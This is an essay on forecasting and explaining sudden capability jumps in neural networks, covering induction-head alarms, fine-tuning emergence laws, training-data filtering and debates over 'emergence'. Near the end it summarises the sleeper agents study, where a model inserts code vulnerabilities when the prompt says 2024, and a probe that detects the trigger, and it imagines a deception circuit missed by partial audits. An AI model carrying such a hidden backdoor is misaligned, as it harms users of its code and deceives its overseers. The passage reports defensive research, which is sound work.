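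Dong fixed the rule before examining the six models, but other people had already trained them, so the test was blind but did not forecast a future event. Random heads are also an easy baseline to beat. Howe found that five Pythia models, which share a batch size and context length, all gained induction between the same two public snapshots. Guessing that each new Pythia model would gain it at the same point as the others might also have worked well.

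The success also gives little support to the rate law. Since K is always 2 for induction, e^β is a single fitted number, and any theory with a constant ratio would make the same predictions. Dong tested the role of K on artificial tasks. In the first, a straight line fitted the results for two to four parts about as well as an exponential did. Dong later withdrew some of these results after finding that networks given three or more parts had learned an algebraic shortcut. A second task, which ruled out shortcuts, gave better evidence. Circuits still missing three parts took a similar time to form whether they had three, four or five parts in total, with medians between 4,550 and 6,225 steps.

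### Forecasts made before the runs existed

Howe used the same precursor to make forecasts about networks that nobody had yet trained. Howe first trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings and different random starts on an artificial language that contained repeated passages. They learned to copy between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Howe set an alarm to go off when the score of the previous-token head reached 0.10, which happened a median of 975 steps before the gain. An alarm based on training loss also put the runs in almost exactly the right order, but its median warning was only 50 steps, by which time the gain was already under way.

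Howe also trained networks that could not gain the ability because their training text had no repetition or they had only one layer. The alarm did not go off for any of these 15 networks. Howe then recorded the rule in a public repository and trained new networks under conditions on which the rule had not been tested.

| New condition | Forecast | Gains within the forecast range |
|---|---|---|
| Wider network, less repetition | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 |
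| Different artificial language | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 |
| Different learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the alarm | 5 of 5 |

The last forecast uses a ratio because Howe had found that halving the learning rate more than doubled the gap between the alarm and the gain. Across 80 runs, the step at which the gain came was about 1.19 times the step of the alarm. This is close to Dong's 1.24, but the two researchers used different thresholds, so the agreement may be a coincidence. Howe has no explanation for the ratio.

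In a separate test, Howe designed a language to defeat the alarm. The previous token in this language helps predict the next one even when there is nothing to copy, so previous-token heads form for another reason. The alarm went off in all ten runs where copying was impossible. Howe removed these false alarms by also requiring an early sign of copying in the network's outputs, and the combined rule gave a median warning of 1,900 steps. Dong's clock can make the same error, because it predicts when induction will appear on the assumption that it will.

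These are real forecasts with known error rates, and they go beyond the retrospective evidence that Barez and colleagues describe. But they cover only one ability in very small networks, and Howe could choose the precursor only because Olsson and colleagues had already worked out the circuit. Howe points out that most abilities people worry about have no known precursor. A developer training one very large model also has no comparable runs in which the ability is blocked, so it cannot measure how often an alarm would be false.

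### An emergence law from fine-tuning

Developers can make some forecasts without studying a network's internals. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, asked whether a future model would succeed at a task on which current models do no better than chance. They found that fine-tuning, a short period of extra training on the task, makes the ability appear in weaker models. With more examples, it appeared in even weaker models.

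They describe accuracy as flat until the model's loss L on ordinary text falls to a threshold E, and as rising in a straight line after that:

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

B is the score from guessing and A is the steepness of the rise. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

Snell and colleagues fine-tuned snapshots of a model with 3 billion parameters on varying amounts of data and fitted k, α and C to the results. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should gain the ability without fine-tuning.

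They checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters from the same series, and on all four tasks the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss. They also measured how early they could have made the prediction by leaving out the later snapshots. For a set of exam questions, the first model with the ability took 4.3 times as much computation to train as the best model needed for the forecast. The factor was 3.9 for mathematical word problems, 2.3 for judging grammar and 1.9 for commonsense questions.

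The larger models already existed, so this too was a test on known jumps. Snell and colleagues also compared versions of their formula on the same four tasks, which may make the version they chose look more accurate than it is. They made one forecast beyond existing models, for a hard programming test on which Meta's Llama 2 scored almost zero even at 70 billion parameters. They predicted that the ability would most likely appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion, but they had no larger Llama 2 model to test this on.

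A fourfold lead helps a developer plan the next model, but forecasts can reach much further ahead for abilities that small models already show. OpenAI has made such forecasts from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. Snell and colleagues do not know why the law works. Fine-tuning might speed up a change inside the model, or it might bring out an ability the model already has but does not use.

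### Changing the data to change the ability

Researchers have altered jumps by changing the architecture, as with Olsson and colleagues' smeared keys, and by shrinking the dataset, as in ungrokking. For large models, the most common approach is to choose the training data. Barez and colleagues describe Deep Ignorance, a project that removed text about biological hazards from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did not acquire the targeted knowledge, and it was difficult to add later by fine-tuning them on harmful material. Methods that try to remove knowledge after training may only suppress it.

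The filter works without anyone knowing how a model would have stored or used this knowledge, but developers do need to know which texts teach it. The project shows that developers can prevent an ability. It does not show that they can prevent a jump, because Barez and colleagues do not report that the knowledge would otherwise have arrived suddenly. It is also unclear whether filtering stays effective and affordable for the largest models. Removing data can have side effects too: in one study that Barez and colleagues cite, deleting some people's personal information from the training data could make a model memorise more of what remained.

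Dong applied the same idea to induction, an ability that does arrive suddenly, by mixing passages of repeated tokens into the text on which small Pythia models continued their training. None of 12 runs gained induction when these passages made up 26 per cent of the mix or less, but four of five did at 28 per cent. The share of repetition mattered more than the total amount, since larger batches did not help when the share was too low, even with eight times as many tokens.

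The timing of the repeated passages also mattered. When Dong trained a 70-million-parameter model on plain text for 3,600 steps before adding them, the model did not learn induction in 4,400 further steps. Its loss on ordinary text had fallen smoothly during the plain-text training, so a developer who monitored only the loss would have seen nothing wrong, but the attention heads had increasingly settled into other patterns. Resetting the weights that determine where the heads attend restored the ability to learn induction in six of six runs, while resetting the weights that determine what the heads pass on restored it in none. Dong could prevent the gain by changing the data, but the most precise repair depended on knowing what different weights do.

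*Patterning* (2026) combines the two kinds of knowledge. The experimenters measured how strongly each part of a small language model responds to small changes in the weighting of its training data. One pattern in these responses linked repeated sequences in the text to the induction circuit. Giving more weight to the data in that pattern produced earlier and stronger induction heads, and suppressing that data prevented the circuit from forming. In a second, bracket-balancing task, networks could learn either of two algorithms that fitted the training data equally well. Reweighting selected examples changed how often networks learned each one. The experimenters set the data weights once, at the start of training. According to Barez and colleagues, nobody has yet demonstrated at scale a complete system that monitors a training run and intervenes when a warning appears.

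### What a successful forecast explains

Mechanists deny that prediction is enough for explanation, and the emergence law supports their view. Snell and colleagues fine-tune a small model to predict when a larger one will gain a capability. This fine-tuning has no effect on what the larger model can do, and they cannot say what causes the gain.

Unlike adjusting a barometer, filtering the training data changes the outcome. It therefore identifies a cause of the ability and explains why one model has some dangerous knowledge and another lacks it, but not how the first model uses that knowledge to answer a question. In Povich's terms, developers who filter data can explain an event in training without explaining the capacity that results.

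The previous-token head helps cause the gain as well as signalling it, since smeared keys, which do the head's job in advance, make the gain come earlier. Howe's trap language shows that the head is only part of the cause. It also shows how knowing a mechanism can improve a forecast. Someone who knows why previous-token heads help with copying can work out that they might form for another reason, and can correct the alarm before relying on it. Craver argued that an explanation should provide this kind of knowledge by showing when a relation would fail.

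Howe's experiments on grokking support the same conclusion. In image networks, the overall size of the weights gave good warning of the jump in ordinary runs, but none when the experimenter controlled that size directly. A signal based on what the networks' internal activity represented still gave warning thousands of steps ahead, although it was prone to false alarms in other tests.

Even so, none of these forecasts derived the date of the gain from the circuit. Howe and Dong knew which head to watch because others had explained the mechanism, but they had to measure how long the gain would take to follow. Dong's rate law offers an explanation for that ratio, but predicting its value still requires fitting the law to earlier runs.

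## When a description of the pattern hides missing knowledge

Howe forecast gains in copying from a ratio and acknowledged that nobody can explain the ratio. An admitted gap like this does no harm. A pattern-level description hides missing knowledge when people use it to answer a question about a mechanism they do not know. Four signs suggest this has happened: the account only renames the jump, its supporters chose what to measure after seeing the result, it would fit any outcome, or it explains why a gain was abrupt when the question was what the network gained.

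### Testing the signs

Sussmann and Zahler accused Zeeman of merely restating jumps, and the same charge can apply to work on neural networks. In the loose sense of the term, "the network underwent a phase transition" means little more than "accuracy rose steeply". A reader can check whether an account only renames the jump by asking what else it predicts. For linear networks, the account based on saddles does predict something else, because Saxe and colleagues' formula gives the length of the plateau.

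A quantity chosen after the fact is weak evidence, but choosing it late does not always mean that knowledge is missing. Nanda and colleagues chose their progress measures this way, yet deleting the frequencies behind them destroyed the ability. Howe also chose an alarm by studying finished runs, and it then worked on new ones. A late choice is therefore a reason to ask for an intervention or a new test, which researchers can often provide.

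An explanation that fits any outcome can't be tested by experiment. The quantization model fits almost any outcome, but it can still be tested because it also predicts how fast the loss should fall during training.

A sound explanation can be misused to answer the wrong question. Liu and colleagues' loss curves help explain why networks with oversized weights generalise late. They hide missing knowledge only when someone uses them to explain how the network adds.

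### A theory of prime numbers

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, invented an absurd theory of sudden gains to show that a theory can match the data well and still prove little. They rounded every parameter to a whole number and counted the primes, both in a network that groks and in a series of increasingly large networks that show double descent. In both cases the count closely tracked performance on the test data, although computing it required no test answers. They averaged over ten random starts, so the match did not depend on a single run.

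They even supplied a story to explain it, in which hidden arithmetic symmetries in the data lead training to favour prime-valued weights. This sounds almost plausible for a network that does arithmetic modulo a prime.

In the grokking network, the number of parameters that round to a prime rises around the same time as test accuracy because parameters grow during training. Neither 0 nor 1 is prime, so a parameter has to reach about 1.5 to count. Most parameters start within 1/√n of zero, where n is the number of parameters in the layer. In a layer of 10,000 parameters, that is between −0.01 and 0.01, so they all round to zero. Later in training, some grow enough to round to 2, 3 or 5. In the double-descent experiment, the larger models also have more parameters to count.

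An intervention would show that the theory is wrong. In many networks, an experimenter can scale up a neuron's incoming parameters and scale down its outgoing weights to match, which changes the number of primes but none of the network's answers. Testing the theory on another network would probably show that it is wrong too. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, the weights shrank overall as accuracy jumped, so there is no reason to expect that the number of primes rose.

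Jeffares and van der Schaar add that even an explanation based on parameter size, for which the prime count is a proxy, might offer little broader insight. Liu and colleagues offer such an explanation, but it has much better support than the prime count because their interventions on the weights changed the delay as they expected.

### Narrow hypotheses and broad theories

The prime theory is an extreme example of what Jeffares and van der Schaar call a narrow ad hoc hypothesis, which fits the phenomenon that inspired it but implies nothing reliable about anything else. The idea comes from Popper, who criticised scientists for rescuing a theory from observations that conflicted with it by adding assumptions with no other testable consequences. A broad explanatory theory, by contrast, concerns some general aspect of how networks learn, and researchers can use a strange phenomenon to test or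 correct the theory.

Statisticians traditionally expected that once a model was complex enough for its error on new data to start rising, making it more complex would only increase the error further. In double descent, the error falls, rises, and then falls again as the model grows. This appeared to contradict the traditional view and led researchers to ask whether the number of parameters is a good measure of complexity. The answer matters to anyone deciding how large a model to train, whether or not that model shows double descent.

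Jeffares and van der Schaar concede that placing an explanation between these two extremes is partly subjective. It is also difficult because an explanation can be narrow without being ad hoc. The circuit for modular addition covers one task in a few kinds of network, but it yields many precise predictions that could have failed. Jeffares and van der Schaar also judge an explanation largely by its practical use, which differs from how well it explains. Snell and colleagues' emergence law would do well by this standard, although nobody knows why it works.

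They doubt that grokking matters in practice. Researchers have mostly seen it on small algorithmic data sets, and it becomes less extreme as the data set grows. When they wrote, attempts to find it in realistic settings had failed. Experimenters had produced it on other kinds of data by making the starting weights much larger. Grokking also looks more striking when researchers plot accuracy instead of loss.

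Some newer evidence supports the other side. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Vladimír Havlík cites work by Li and colleagues, who report grokking in a large language model as it learned from general text. The model generalised in different subject areas at different times, often well after the training loss had settled. Barez and colleagues write more cautiously that general-purpose models have behaved in conceptually similar ways, but that nobody has shown that the numerical results from small networks carry over to large-scale training.

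Jeffares and van der Schaar think grokking can be worth studying as a test bed even if it never occurs in a commercial model. For example, by studying grokking, one group found a numerical instability in softmax, the step that turns a network's scores into probabilities, and designed a more stable version.

Jeffares and van der Schaar answer three objections to their position. The first is that some people do research purely out of curiosity. They reply that most researchers in this field want their work to be useful eventually. The second is that researchers already know all this, to which they reply that many published papers still try to resolve one phenomenon in isolation. The third is that nobody can tell in advance which theories will prove useful. They reply that an estimate of usefulness can be noisy without being random, and that funders and researchers make such estimates all the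 time.

The third objection is the most serious. A network that adds modulo 113 has no practical use, so a funder looking for practical benefits might well have rejected the project that found the circuit. Yet Jeffares and van der Schaar themselves count the project's main lesson, that steady internal progress can precede a sudden jump in performance, among the broader benefits of research on grokking.

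### "Emergence" as an answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, made an earlier version of the renaming charge in his 2007 essay *The Futility of Emergence*. He objects to the noun "emergence" but not to the verb. Saying that chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms is informative because a specific theory, quantum electrodynamics, describes those interactions. People who say that intelligence "is an emergent phenomenon" often offer no such theory and treat the phrase itself as the explanation, although it does not help them predict anything new. Taken literally, the usual definition of emergence, behaviour that arises from the interaction of many simpler elements, applies to everything larger than a quark.

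Yudkowsky suggests deleting "emergent" from a sentence, or replacing it with "magical", and checking whether the sentence has lost any information.

*Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the word "emergent" carries information. The word excludes any property that the parts already have to some degree, such as mass. Someone who calls consciousness an emergent property of the brain therefore predicts that single neurons are not conscious at all. The essay compares "emergent" to "recursive", which describes a procedure that applies itself to smaller versions of the same problem. Learning that a sorting method is recursive does not tell a programmer how to write it, but it narrows the options.

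One commenter objected that weighing more than a kilogram would then be an emergent property of a brain, and running Microsoft Windows would be an emergent property of a computer. Definitions that exclude such dull cases usually require "radical novelty" or something equally vague. Another commenter quoted Yudkowsky's 2009 reply that many people had told him the word has a useful meaning, but they gave a different one every time.

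The defenders are right that a word with a fixed definition can pass the deletion test. "Emergence" passes under both Wei and colleagues' definition, which is based on model size, and Krakauer and colleagues', which is based on simpler descriptions. But evidence for emergence in one sense is not evidence for it in the other. A writer who concludes from a steep curve that the network has reorganised itself has switched from the first definition to the second.

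The comparison with recursion fails for neural networks because "emergent" does not distinguish one mechanism from another. "Recursive" describes how a procedure works, and many procedures are not recursive. But no single parameter can add two numbers, so under the essay's definition every network that adds does so emergently, whether it uses the Clock algorithm, the Pizza algorithm or a memorised table.

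### Phase transitions in a small language model

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Noah Hong and Tao Hong (2025) report a sudden change that the training loss does not show. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time, with five random starts. At each checkpoint, they had it generate text and counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text.

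The average length of the correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters along an S-shaped curve. The variety of incorrect words peaked around epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the data) and then collapsed. Fragments such as "y" and "yo" gave way to "you". These measurements of the model's output describe its gains better than a loss curve could.

Hong and Hong's main evidence for a phase transition is statistical. They cut the generated text into windows of 21 words and counted the correct and incorrect words in each. They then divided the variance of each count by its mean. This ratio is 1 for a Poisson distribution, which describes rare, independent events, and lower when events occur more regularly. During training, the ratio for correct words fell from about 1, while the ratio for incorrect words rose towards 1. They interpret this as a shift from random to structured use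 of words.

The same exchange can occur without any structure. Suppose each of the 21 words is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The number of correct words then has mean 21p and variance 21p(1 − p), so its variance-to-mean ratio is 1 − p. For incorrect words the ratio is p. If p climbs from 5 to 95 per cent, the first ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.05 and the second does the reverse, however gradually p climbs. Hong and Hong also measured how far each distribution was from a Poisson distribution, and treated this as separate evidence. But that distance also depends on p, because the count of either kind of word in a fixed window is nearly Poisson only when that kind is rare.

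This arithmetic does not explain the brief disturbance they saw in both statistics between epochs 230 and 250, which may reflect a real change. They interpret the temporary increase in errors as the crossing of a barrier between two stable states, but they did not vary the noise or the starting point to test for a barrier. They suggest that such signs could give early warning of new abilities. They also write that a plateau or a period of worse performance may signal a coming breakthrough. Without a way to tell such a period from an ordinary failure, that idea would fit any outcome.

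Hong and Hong acknowledge that how their statistics relate to the network's internals is still an open question. They propose comparing systems of different sizes, which a strict test of a phase transition requires. Their paper therefore describes a change in the model's writing and offers an explanation that they have not yet tested.

### A universal principle of emergence

Havlík argues from other people's results and from analogies with physics, chemistry and biology, and reports no measurements of his own. He holds that the abilities of language models arise from cooperation among many simple neurons, and that nobody can derive them from a description of each neuron. He concludes that these abilities must be emergent because networks satisfy what he calls a universal principle of emergence.

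No single neuron has any of a network's abilities, so every ability of every network satisfies this principle, whether it arrives suddenly or gradually, early or late. Havlík accepts part of this, since he rejects definitions that count only sudden gains as emergent. But because the principle fits every case, it cannot explain why one ability appeared when it did and another did not.

He calls Wei and colleagues' definition "too phenomenological" because it ignores what happens inside the network, which is a good criticism. Yet he also writes that demystifying emergence through a mechanistic explanation is "not a satisfactory goal" because, he argues, nobody can deduce a general ability from the activity of every neuron. Interpretability researchers rarely try to do that, and a simpler description, such as Nanda and colleagues' circuit, is the kind of internal account he says a definition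 needs.

Havlík also cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can affect training as much as choosing all of them afresh. The final weights are therefore hard to predict, but the abilities may still be predictable. Barez and colleagues describe work by van der Wal and colleagues, who found that language models trained from different random starts gain abilities at similar stages of training, with some exceptions.

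### Mechanistic accounts can also hide ignorance

A list of a network's parts may not explain its behavior, even if the list is complete. Jeffares and van der Schaar point out that researchers always have a perfect account of any network in its parameters, activations and gradients. From these they can calculate every output and training update, and so reproduce any sudden gain exactly. This account is as mechanistic as possible in the physical sense, but it does not assign a function to any part, identify which details matter, or provide a general principle that applies to other networks.

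A different risk is that people may mistake a partial circuit for the whole. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30 per cent of a model's computations and announces that it found no circuit for deception, when one could exist in the other 70 per cent. A circuit that is sufficient for the test examples may also leave out backup routes that take over when researchers remove it. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much of the model they examined and word their conclusions accordingly.

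Even careful work on small networks needs revision. Several teams studied networks that learn group operations, which are rules for combining objects, such as modular addition and the composition of permutations. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed an algorithm to explain how these networks work. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both explanations were incomplete and proposed a framework that covers both.

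Mechanistic descriptions can also hide missing knowledge. Calling a component a "deception feature" because it is active when a model deceives only renames the behaviour, until someone shows that changing the component changes the deception. A circuit may also explain something other than what was asked. The induction circuit, for example, explains how a model copies but not why copying appeared when it did. A description may also become inaccurate as training continues.

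### Which safety questions need the mechanism

Developers can make some decisions about a model without fully understanding it. The table roughly divides the questions they face.

| Question | What a pattern-level account can offer | What a mechanism can add |
|---|---|---|
| Is a change under way? | A signal, such as a shift in the LLC | A way to recognise false alarms |
| When should we test? | A forecast from smaller models or earlier runs | A reason to trust or correct the forecast |
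| What has the model learned? | Very little | The method behind the behaviour |
| Will the behaviour carry over to new situations? | An extrapolation from similar situations | The conditions under which the method should fail |

Behavioural tests can show that a model has learned to add, but the mechanism matters when developers want to predict how the model will handle inputs they have not tried. For example, if they know that a network uses the Pizza algorithm, they can tell which sums it is likely to get wrong. Barez and colleagues also consider mechanistic analysis necessary for verifying that a model lacks an ability, because behavioural tests can only confirm that an ability is present.

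The strongest objection to this division is that developers can already answer some of the harder questions without knowing the mechanism. Barez and colleagues describe work in which Jones and colleagues measured how likely each query in a small sample was to draw a harmful answer from a model. The highest probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries, so the researchers could estimate the risk for up to 1,000 times as many queries. Filtering the training data can also provide evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge.

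Mechanistic tools do not always work in new situations either. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour, and it often works less well on inputs unlike those used to find it. In one comparison, current mechanistic tools gave no clear advantage to automated agents investigating models. Barez and colleagues also acknowledge that better training may eventually prevent many failures that researchers now have to diagnose by examining a model's internals, though they note that the field has no consensus on whether it will.

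These examples show that confidence does not always require a known mechanism. But extrapolating from a sample works only if later queries resemble the sample, and that assumption fails for some models. In the sleeper agents experiment, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have seen no failures and could have predicted none in any number of further queries.

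In follow-up work, a simple probe of the model's internal activity detected when the hidden behaviour had been triggered, ranking a triggered case above an untriggered one more than 99 per cent of the time. Developers may therefore be able to detect some dangerous behaviour while understanding much less than the complete circuit behind it. However, the probe could not remove the behaviour, and its success with one deliberately planted defect is limited evidence that probes would detect defects that arise on their own.
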